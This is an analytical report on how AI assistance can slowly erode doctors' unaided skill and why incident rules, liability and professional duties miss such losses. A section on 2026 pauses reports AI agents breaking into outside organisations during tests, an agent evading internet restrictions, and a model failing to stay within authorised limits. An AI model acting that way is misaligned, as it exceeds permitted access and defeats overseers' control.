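The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or as well as the provider stated. The clinic's AI marks lesions as intended and the recorded rate stays at 34%, so neither description applies. A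 doctor's loss of skill is also not one of the results listed in *Article 3*.

An outage could expose the loss indirectly, but a report would name the outage as the cause. Suppose the AI fails for a day in month 24, a doctor misses a lesion that it would have marked, and the patient later becomes seriously ill. By then, half of the gap between the doctors' results with and without the AI comes from skill they have lost since it arrived. The outage qualifies as an incident because temporary downtime is one of the Commission's examples, and it counts as a cause because the harm would not have occurred without it. The obvious remedy would be a more reliable server. The provider might even argue that it has nothing to report, because the guidance excludes harm due to unexpected errors by users.

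For a medical device, the report would not fall under the AI Act's Article 73, which limits reports about such devices to breaches of fundamental rights. Other EU rules cover injuries caused by these devices, and they define an incident more broadly, to include "deterioration in the characteristics or performance of a device" and any undesirable side-effect. Article 88 of the Medical Device Regulation also requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in minor incidents, so European law already contains at least one trigger based on a trend. But that trigger counts problems with the device, and a doctor's declining skill would qualify only if regulators read "side-effect" to include effects on the people who operate it.

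Some of the Commission's criteria would describe a slow loss quite well. The criteria for environmental damage include the original condition, how long the damage lasts, how far it extends and whether anyone can reverse it. The clinic could apply the same criteria to its doctors' skill. For infrastructure, permanently disabling a critical node counts as irreversible if repair or replacement would take years. Retraining people to run a power grid by hand might also take years, but the guidance's examples of irreversible disruption all concern equipment, pollution or lost records.

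The reporting duty in Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. It applies to high-risk systems, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Until then, the reporting duty probably applies to few systems, if any.

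Even after those dates, the Act will generally cover an older system only if its design undergoes "significant changes", although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private clinic that bought its tool in 2026 might therefore stay outside the Act for as long as it used the tool, while its doctors' skill kept falling.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic under the law if it could kill or seriously injure more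 than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, "arising from a single incident". The single-incident requirement excludes a loss spread over thousands of clinics and many years, however large the total.

Reporting deadlines also depend on an event. Californian developers have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York's law keeps a 72-hour limit, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, requires a report to include the date of the incident. The clinic could supply a starting rate and a present rate, but any date it gave would be arbitrary.

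New York's original text was broader in one respect. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes a version that counted a critical failure of "technical or organizational controls" as a safety incident if the failure suggested that the model could cause critical harm. Staff who approve an AI's work by reflex are arguably a failed organisational control, although it would be hard to say when the control failed. The state has since amended the law, bringing it closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

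The OECD's definitions come closest to covering slow erosion. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) includes a "circumstance" as well as an event, and notes that smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one. The clinic has no smaller incidents while its AI keeps working, but its doctors' falling skill is a circumstance that could plausibly lead to a patient's injury, so it probably counts as a hazard.

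Calling the loss a hazard doesn't oblige anyone to act on it, because the OECD wrote its definitions to give governments a common vocabulary. According to the OECD article *Name it to tame it*, the definitions also help the OECD collect cases for its AI Incidents Monitor, which draws on publicly available material. If the clinic never publishes its unaided rate, the loss won't appear in the monitor.

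Legislators have sensible reasons to write rules around events. An inspector can investigate an event, and a court can decide whether a company reported it on time. The Commission's guidance warns that without a test of seriousness, authorities could receive many reports that require no action. If every workplace had to report any skill that might be fading, reports of serious losses would be hard to find among the rest.

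### Duties that do not wait for an incident

Besides requiring incident reports, the AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance "throughout their lifetime" and use it to check that they still comply with the Act (Article 72). If a provider has reason to think a system no longer complies, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. A gradual fall in a system's accuracy could therefore lead to intervention before it hurt anyone.

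The law defines an AI system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. The provider could monitor the clinic's detection rate for ten years, find it steady at 34%, and meet this part of its duty without learning anything about the doctors. Article 72 mentions analysing how a system interacts with other AI systems, where relevant, but doesn't mention changes in the people who use it.

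Article 72 can be read more broadly. The requirements that a provider must keep checking include Article 14, on human oversight. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a system effectively and should remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. A provider could reasonably conclude that checking this requires finding out whether users still catch the system's errors. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template. If the template included a test of users without the AI, Article 72 would cover much of what the clinic is missing.

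The Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models also extend beyond incidents. Providers of these models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including reasonably foreseeable negative effects on society as a whole that can spread at scale. In principle, this could cover a widespread loss of skill. But act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that serious incidents are again what these providers must report to the authorities under Article 55.

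### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

AI companies have their own rules for when to add safeguards or hold back a model. OpenAI's are in its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI tracks a capability if its risk is "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, each with a High and a Critical threshold. These criteria may change, since Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules.

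One clinic's loss is far too small for this framework, which OpenAI never meant for such cases. A whole profession's loss of skill might be severe enough, and after a generation it might be irremediable. But it probably still wouldn't count as measurable, which OpenAI takes to mean that evaluations of the model can track the potential for harm, because no test of the clinic's AI can show that a doctor has stopped practising the skill.

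Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also contains capability thresholds, including CB-2, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic judged in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had not crossed CB-2. The policy's third version, in force since February 2026, adds Risk Reports in which the company assesses the dangers of its models. Anthropic could use these reports to discuss a slow loss without waiting for a threshold or an incident. The same version dropped a pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

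Such a threshold can work well for the danger it describes. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and restricted access to the model's full hacking abilities. But a model crosses these thresholds by becoming more capable, and people can lose a skill while using a model that never changes.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies did stop work in 2026 when they had an event to respond to. During tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic models broke into the systems of three outside organisations.

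OpenAI's incident report, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. On 18 August OpenAI announced that for two weeks it had paused the reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

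Anthropic's breaches took longer to become public. The company disclosed them on 30 July, although the tests dated back to April. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted cyber evaluations involving outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped work again in September. On 20 September, an agent in training got round a restriction on its internet access. By 25 September, OpenAI had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and resume training only when confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

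The companies took days or weeks to pause once they knew about a breach. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra followed test results, so a visible accident isn't always necessary, but those tests also measured what a model did. These cases are weak evidence about how the companies would respond to a slow loss, because the breaches were also embarrassing, possibly unlawful, and harmful to outsiders who could complain. The companies might also respond quickly to a gradual loss if it had angry victims, and they might not respond quickly to a single event that embarrassed nobody.

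### Decisions too small to refuse

Even without an event, managers usually have to decide whether to renew an AI system's licence, and each renewal is a chance to stop using the system. In *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966), the economist Alfred Kahn explained why a series of such chances may not be enough.

Kahn's example was the loss of passenger trains to Ithaca, New York. The railway had been the only way in and out of town that was reliable in all weather. When the weather was good, people drove, flew or took the bus. Each choice was sensible, but together they left the railway with too little revenue to cover the cost of the service. Kahn asked how much each resident would have pledged every year just to keep the trains available. If that was more than the resident spent on tickets, as Kahn thought it was in his own case, the market had failed to that extent. Residents never had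 to decide whether the town should have a railway, because each choice they made was about a single trip.

The ability of the clinic's doctors to work without the AI is a similar reserve, which the clinic needs only when the AI is down or wrong. A manager who turns the AI on for today's patients isn't deciding whether the clinic should keep that reserve, but a few hundred such choices together determine whether it does.

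The ecologist William Odum applied Kahn's idea to the environment in 1982. Almost half the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared between 1950 and 1970, through many small conversions that nobody planned as a whole. Odum thought the public might well have chosen to preserve the marshes if anyone had asked. Both cases depend on a guess about how people would have answered, and people can more easily say they would have paid for a railway than actually pay for one. Small decisions can also add up to something good, as when residents improve their houses one by one and make the whole street more pleasant.

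Now suppose the clinic renews its AI licence every month for two years. Each renewal brings a benefit of 1 and does 1.5 of harm through lost skill, but the clinic records the harm as 0. After 24 renewals, the clinic has recorded a gain of 24, while the actual result is 24 × (1 − 1.5), a loss of 12.

If the manager had considered all 24 months at once, using the same records, she would still have expected a gain of 24, so the monthly schedule didn't cause the problem in this case. If the clinic had recorded the true cost, the first renewal would have shown a loss of 0.5 and she could have stopped there.

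The problem is harder to spot if the early renewals really are worthwhile. Suppose the true cost is 0.12 for the first renewal, 0.24 for the second, and so on up to 2.88 for the last. The total is still 36, so the clinic again loses 12.

| Renewals so far | Recorded total | True total | True value of the latest renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +8 | +3.68 | +0.04 |
| 12 | +12 | +2.64 | −0.44 |
| 16 | +16 | −0.32 | −0.92 |
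| 24 | +24 | −12.00 | −1.88 |

The clinic should stop after the eighth renewal. But auditors who counted every cost at the end of the first year would find the clinic still better off than if it had never bought the AI. They would have to check separately whether the latest renewals had been worthwhile.

Even when skill is measured, its loss can go unrecorded. One month's loss is far too small to distinguish from chance, so a manager who looks only for the effect of the latest renewal may record no loss in good faith.

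Stopping also becomes less attractive as the loss grows. A trial that compared examinations with and without the AI would show a benefit of six points at the start and twelve after 24 months. Managers who didn't have the original 28% for comparison could conclude that the AI had become twice as useful.

### Quinn's self-torturer

Kahn's travellers never faced the choice as a whole, but the philosopher Warren Quinn argued in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990) that someone who perfectly understands the entire sequence can have the same trouble stopping.

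Quinn imagined a man who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Every week the man may try out the settings before returning to his present one. He can then stay there or move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never move back down. Neighbouring settings feel the same to him, so he always prefers to take the money and move up. Yet the highest settings are so painful that he would gladly return his whole fortune to get back to 0.

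His preferences are circular. He prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. Quinn did not think this made the man irrational. He argued that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though he will want to take one more step when he gets there.

Several philosophers rejected Quinn's description of the case. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy argued in *Self Torture and Group Beneficence* (1997) that neighbouring settings can differ even if the man can't tell them apart in a single comparison. For instance, over many trials he might report pain slightly more often at the higher setting. At some point, then, the next step must add more expected pain than the money is worth, and he should stop before taking it.

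Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore (2006) also defended the usual view that rational preferences do not go in circles. They argued that it is contradictory to say that no step does perceptible harm but the steps together do. If each step does a small perceptible harm, they said, the man is using a rule of thumb that ignores small differences. This rule saves effort in a single choice but can mislead someone who applies it a thousand times.

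Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman (2012) accepted more of Quinn's puzzle. In their view, the man has a vague goal, a life without too much pain, and no single step determines whether he achieves it. He may therefore take any particular step, provided that he stops before the pain becomes too great, though the goal does not specify exactly where.

If Arntzenius and McCarthy are right, the clinic's managers can solve their version of the puzzle by pooling enough measurements to estimate how much skill would be lost in another month. If Quinn or Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, the managers may not be able to identify the month in which to stop even with perfect measurements, so they would have to choose a limit and keep to it. Both remedies require the managers to judge the cumulative loss, and they can't use either if they don't measure the skill at all.

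Quinn's man has some advantages over the managers. He can feel setting 0 and setting 1,000 every week before he decides, but the managers can't go back and watch their doctors work as they did before the AI. He also bears all the pain himself, while some of the harm at the clinic falls on patients who have no say in the renewal. But the managers can turn back, since doctors can retrain.

The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou applied the puzzle to pollution in *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2006). She argued that a group could pollute its way to a disaster that all its members wanted to avoid, because each additional bit of pollution makes no noticeable difference. This could happen even without the conflicts of interest that people often use to explain environmental damage, in which each polluter gains while others are harmed. A clinic could similarly drift into a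 loss that its managers, doctors and patients would all have refused if they had considered it as a whole.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh drew a related distinction between risks to humanity as a whole. A decisive risk is an abrupt catastrophe, such as a superintelligent AI escaping human control. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes irreversible collapse. In her main scenario, the disruptions are manipulation, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic instability and violations of rights, and each makes the others worse.

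Her accumulative path has a dramatic event only at the end. An outage at the clinic in month 24 is a small example. The clinic loses twice as many detections in a day without the AI as it would have at the start, even though the outage is no worse.

Kasirzadeh offers the accumulative path as a hypothesis and does not assign it a probability. Slow disruption also gives people time to adapt, so her scenario depends on the damage outpacing repair. It includes many events along the way, such as cyberattacks and rights violations. These have dates and victims, and existing laws require someone to report many of them. If regulators combined those reports across sectors, they might notice much of the accumulation she fears. They could not detect the clinic's loss this way, because it generates no reports until the AI fails.

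## Why no single party answers for the total loss

Responsibility is diffuse when many parties contribute to a harm and none answers for the total. After a doctor misses a lesion during the AI's outage in month 24, the patient's family may ask who let the clinic's doctors get so out of practice. The supplier sold a tool that works. The manager left it on because the doctors found more lesions with it. The doctors used the tool the clinic gave them, and the body that certifies them never asked them to work without it.

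People often confuse three explanations for why no single party answers for the total loss. So many people may have contributed that each deserves little blame. Nobody may have had enough control over the AI to deserve any. Or each may have expected someone else to act. The distinction matters because a remedy for one can fail to address the others. For example, giving people more control over the AI does nothing if they are all waiting for each other to act.

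### Many contributors

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. He thought that blaming whoever is in charge, or everyone collectively, distorts what responsibility means.

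In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability in computing, one of which is the problem of many hands. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) revisit her list and describe the other three: developers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer as if it were a moral actor, and companies own software without being liable for it. The clinic's software has no bug to excuse and has done nothing to be blamed for, so only many hands and ownership without liability apply.

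People in large organisations often say that if they hadn't done something, someone else would have. The clinic's manager could say this about leaving the AI on. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, replies that if this excuse clears her, it also clears everyone who might have replaced her, so nobody would be responsible.

The excuse doesn't work for the clinic's loss as a whole either. Suppose any one of three steps would have preserved the doctors' skill: the supplier building in a practice mode, the manager scheduling some examinations without the AI, or the certifying body requiring such examinations. Then the loss happened only because none of the three parties acted. Each can truthfully say that the others could have prevented it, but each could also have prevented it alone.

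Thompson accepts that blaming individuals has a limit. After a financial crisis or an oil spill, an inquiry can add up everyone's mistakes and still find that the total damage far exceeds them. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, consider such conclusions "too quick". In another paper, they distinguish a responsibility void, where nobody is responsible for an outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. The clinic looks more like fragmentation. The supplier can answer for the missing practice mode and the manager for the timetable, but the family still has nobody to ask about all six points.

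### Too little control to deserve blame

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between courses of action. The operator of an ordinary machine learns from the manual what to expect, so control and the responsibility that comes with it pass from the manufacturer to the operator. But if a machine keeps learning in use, neither of them may be able to predict what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that learns from a building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer, who could not have foreseen this.

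Matthias's responsibility gap concerns harm from an AI that behaves unexpectedly, but the clinic's AI marks lesions just as its manual promised. Bainbridge had warned in 1983 that automation erodes its operators' skill, and the managers could have switched the AI off for some examinations in any week. They had the control that Matthias requires for responsibility, at least at the start. By month 24, a doctor may no longer be able to tell when the AI has missed something, and it is less fair to blame her without that knowledge. Erosion can therefore open a responsibility gap that didn't exist when the clinic bought the tool.

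Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into four kinds: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. A gap in active responsibility means that people don't recognise a duty, or aren't equipped to meet it, before anything has gone wrong. This fits the clinic better than a gap in culpability does.

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that AI creates too much responsibility, not too little. He starts with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver deserves no blame, but it would be callous to call it bad luck and walk away. He owes the parents an explanation. For Kiener, people are answerable in this way if they contributed to a harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. When a self-driving car crashes, the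 engineers, testers, regulators and users may all meet this condition.

In practice, nobody can call all these people to account, and singling out a few would be arbitrary. Kiener suggests that a suitable person could take responsibility by declaring that she does, and that others could then hold her to it without injustice.

Kiener's condition works less well for the clinic. Everyone who builds or uses a self-driving car has some obligation to prevent crashes, but it is much less clear that anyone was obliged to preserve the doctors' unaided skill. If nobody was, several people may be answerable for the missed lesion, but the condition gives no reason to hold anyone answerable for the loss of skill that led to it.

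### Expecting someone else to act

People may also fail to act because others could act instead. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had students sit in separate rooms and talk over an intercom, supposedly about the strains of college life. The other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker began to stammer, begged for help, choked and went quiet, as if having a seizure. Some students believed only they could hear this, while others believed one or four other people could too.

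| Other listeners, as the student believed | Number of students | Reported it before the voice cut out | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

All the students who thought they were alone eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who thought four others were listening. Those who stayed in their rooms still showed concern. Many had trembling hands or sweating palms, and they often asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still trying to decide whether to help.

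The victim cares less about whether a particular person helps than about whether anyone does. If each of n listeners has a probability P of helping, and they decide independently, the probability that at least one helps is

1 − (1 − P)ⁿ

The percentages in the table imply that the chance of at least one listener helping by the time the voice cut out was 85% with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five. The extra people almost exactly made up for each one's reluctance, although Darley and Latané calculated that help from five would have arrived more slowly.

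Footage of real conflicts is more encouraging. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied 219 public arguments and fights recorded by surveillance cameras in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster in *Would I be Helped?*. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them. On average, 16.3 bystanders were present and 3.8 intervened. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds of help by 1.1.

These figures weaken the claim that a crowd will stand and watch, but they don't refute the 1968 experiment, because Philpot and colleagues did not test whether each person would have been more likely to help if alone. They also counted even a calming gesture as an intervention, and their footage came from city centres with many bars and restaurants.

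A slow loss lacks most of the features that make a fight easy to respond to. According to EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology*, Latané and Darley thought that before helping, a bystander must notice the event, see it as an emergency and decide that it is her job to act. Anyone watching a fight completes the first two steps in seconds. Philpot and colleagues suggest that any sign of danger prompts people to step in, but a fall of a quarter of a point a month gives no such sign. Even a seizure can be ambiguous. In the experiment, 26 of 65 students said afterwards that they hadn't known exactly what was happening.

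Other people's calm can make this worse. Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior* describes pluralistic ignorance, in which people unsure whether help is needed take everyone else's inaction as evidence that it isn't. Unlike the students on the intercom, the clinic's doctors can see each other, and each sees colleagues working contentedly with the AI on. A worried doctor also has no deadline for speaking up, since next month will do just as well.

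If six parties each have a 30% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that at least one does is 88%, but it falls to 11% if each has only a 2% chance. Even 11% is probably too high, because the parties aren't independent: they rely on the same recorded detection rate, so they are likely to miss the loss together.

### What each party sees, wants and can stop

The table follows the clinic's loss along the supply chain. The integrator is the supplier that turns a general-purpose model into the lesion tool. The entries are judgements about the invented case, and real organisations will differ.

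| Party | What it sees | What it gains from | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Test results and total use of the model | Capable models and sales | Access to the model |
| Integrator | The tool's accuracy and the faults clinics report | Sales and renewals | Sale of the tool, or a version without a practice mode |
| Clinic | A recorded detection rate of 34% | Lesions found and patients treated | Use of the tool in some or all examinations |
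| Doctor | Her own patients, with the AI's marks on the screen | Quick, accurate examinations | Her own use of the AI, if the clinic lets her |
| Training body | Examination results, mostly from early in a career | Enough doctors of a good standard | Certification of doctors who fail its tests |
| Regulator | Product documents and reported incidents | Safe products without long delays | Sale or use of an unsafe product |

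The second column does not include the unaided rate. The doctor comes closest to observing it, because she may sense that she searches less carefully than she used to. But her own results would be poor evidence. If five doctors split 100 unaided examinations a month evenly, each would do 20, and the standard error of each doctor's monthly rate would be about ten percentage points. The model developer could stop the most clinics at once, but it is the furthest from any doctor's work.

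The EU AI Act divides most of the duties for high-risk systems between the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Here the integrator is the provider and the clinic is the deployer. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers non-EU providers that sell into the EU, so it would apply to a foreign integrator.

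The 2026 amendments could narrow what counts as high-risk. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced*, written before the final text, functions that only assist users were expected to no longer qualify automatically. The article mentioned features whose failure would not endanger health or safety. A tool that misses lesions could endanger patients, so the clinic's AI probably remains high-risk even though it only assists.

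The provider's duties on human oversight (Article 14) and monitoring (Article 72) depend partly on the deployer, which may have to carry out some oversight measures and supply some performance data. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system based on them, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

This division is sensible for faults in the product, but it can leave each side relying on the other to monitor the doctors' skill. If the integrator's instructions don't mention unaided performance, the clinic can follow them fully without measuring it, and will then have no figures to send back.

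A court or regulator might decide that doctors who can no longer catch the AI's errors lack the "competence" that Article 26 requires for overseeing it. The clinic would then have to maintain their skill. However, the article sets no level of competence and requires no test of it. It also covers only the clinic's own use of the AI, so if a doctor leaves with weaker skills than she arrived with, her next employer bears the loss.

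### Twenty hospitals and one pool of staff

That loss to other employers can leave everyone worse off even when each decision to adopt AI is sensible. Suppose twenty hospitals recruit from the same pool of trained doctors. A hospital that adopts AI gains 10, but its doctors lose skill, which causes a total loss of 40. Because doctors move between hospitals, the twenty hospitals share this loss equally, at 2 each. The adopter therefore gains 8 overall, and each of the other nineteen loses 2.

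If k other hospitals have already adopted, a hospital that stays out ends at −2k. If it adopts, it ends at 10 − 2(k + 1) = 8 − 2k, which is better by 8 whatever the others do.

| Hospitals that adopt | Result for each adopter | Result for each of the others | Total for all twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +8 | −2 | −30 |
| 5 | 0 | −10 | −150 |
| 10 | −10 | −20 | −300 |
| 20 | −30 | – | −600 |

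When all twenty hospitals have adopted the AI, each has gained 10 and lost 40, for a net of −30. Only 2 of that 40 comes from its own decision, so a hospital that blames the others is mostly right. If it alone gave up the AI, its net would fall to −38.

The hospitals in this example know every figure in the table and still end up at −30. Measuring the loss is therefore not enough when the party measuring it bears only a twentieth of the loss its decision causes.

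The result depends on c, the cost of each adoption to the pool. A hospital gains by adopting whenever c is below 200, because its own share of the cost is then less than 10. The twenty hospitals together gain only if c is below 10. Between 10 and 200, each hospital's interest conflicts with the group's. The figure of 40 is invented, and if the real cost were 5, all twenty hospitals would be right to adopt. The example also assumes that every adoption does the same damage, but the loss might level off once most doctors rely on AI.

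### Liability, professional rules and a named owner

Liability would change the hospitals' decision. If an adopter had to pay for the harm it does to others, which is 38 in the example, its gain of 8 would become a loss of 30. Partial liability could also work, because an adopter that expected to pay more than 21% of the harm (8 divided by 38) would do better to stay out.

A hospital that sued would struggle to prove which earlier employer had worn down a doctor's skill, and by how much, because even a clinic's pooled results take years to show a decline. If the hospital's chance of winning were below 21%, the employer would still profit from adoption. A fixed charge on adoption would avoid the need for proof, but hospitals that took care to keep their doctors in practice would pay as much as those that did not.

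A professional body could instead require doctors to practise without AI. Suppose regular unaided sessions keep up the skill of a hospital's doctors. The sessions reduce the hospital's gain by 4 and cut its damage to the pool from 40 to 4. If all twenty hospitals hold them, each ends at 10 − 4 − 4, or +2, which is better than having no AI at all. But a hospital that skips the sessions keeps that 4 and bears only 1.8 of the extra damage, so a voluntary agreement is likely to fail. If doctors needed the sessions to keep their licences, no hospital could gain by skipping them. A licence requirement would also still apply when a doctor changed hospitals, unlike a duty placed on her employer.

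The remaining option is to name someone in advance to answer for the loss. Thompson proposes overseers who watch for defects in how an organisation works and either fix them or recommend changes. If the overseers neglect this duty, everyone knows whom to blame, even when many people caused the harm. He admits the irony of solving the problem of many hands by adding more, though the overseers' responsibilities would be more precisely defined.

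Waiting until after a disaster to assign responsibility has often disappointed people. Thompson's example is the commission on the 11 September 2001 attacks. It interviewed hundreds of people and wrote a 567-page report, but chose not to blame individuals. One of its chairmen later said that a list of culprits would have split the commission.

The 1968 experiment gives some indirect support for naming an owner, because students acted faster and more often when they alone had the duty to help. But those students faced an obvious emergency that lasted two minutes, while a clinic's overseer would have to spend years watching figures that barely move. Thompson's case for overseers rests on argument and a few examples of failure, not on a comparison of organisations with and without them.

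The owner must also be responsible for enough of the total loss. An overseer at one of the twenty hospitals who cared only about that hospital would recommend adopting, because the hospital gains 8 by doing so. An owner of n hospitals bears 2n of the damage from each adoption, so adopting stops being worthwhile once she owns more than five. When many employers share a pool of staff, the owner would probably have to be a regional or national body.

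Thompson wants overseers to be both independent and knowledgeable, but he recognises that these requirements can conflict, because people learn how an organisation really works by working in it. At the clinic, the person who knows most about how the doctors search for lesions is probably another doctor there. She would have to report on her colleagues, and she has spent the same 24 months working with the AI switched on.

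## Evidence on skill and understanding

So far, this report has assumed that the doctors lose skill. Studies of people's unaided performance can show whether such losses happen, but they are rare. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, looked for direct evidence of how doctors perform unaided after using AI and found one study.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that started using AI at the end of 2021. The AI marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. The centres were in a randomized trial that switched the AI on or off by date, so the same doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

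In roughly three months before the AI arrived, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI (22.4%). The data are compatible with a true fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The 28% and 22% in the clinic example come from this study, but the example spreads the fall over 24 months and assumes a much higher detection rate with the AI on. The doctors in Poland found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients when the AI was helping them. Across all examinations, with or without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% to 24.0%. A manager who compared that rate with a fixed baseline would have seen the drop, so the study is a poor example of a loss that a good overall metric hides.

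A manager who compared days with AI to days without it in the same months would have reached a more favorable conclusion, because AI seemed to add almost three points, though chance could easily explain the difference. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier randomized trials of these tools exaggerated the benefit because the doctors were already doing worse on their days without AI.

The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would also explain the low rate with the AI on. Doctors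 may also have hurried, but the records did not include how long they spent looking.

The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors, and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen men, a change small enough to be chance. It fell most at the two centres where it had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues say this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

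Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the fall but doubted that it was a loss worth preventing. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, they proposed that doctors had reallocated their skill. When a tool reliably spots adenomas, doctors may spend less effort on spotting them and more on exposing the whole bowel lining. According to the letter, this is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills they need when the AI is absent or wrong. The study can't distinguish reallocation from plain loss because it didn't measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else. In a reply printed alongside the letter, three of the Polish study's authors called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

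### Later and larger colonoscopy studies

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), the closest thing to a follow-up to the Polish study, found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori co-authored both studies, so the two results don't come from opposing research groups. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that needs no laboratory analysis.

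| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

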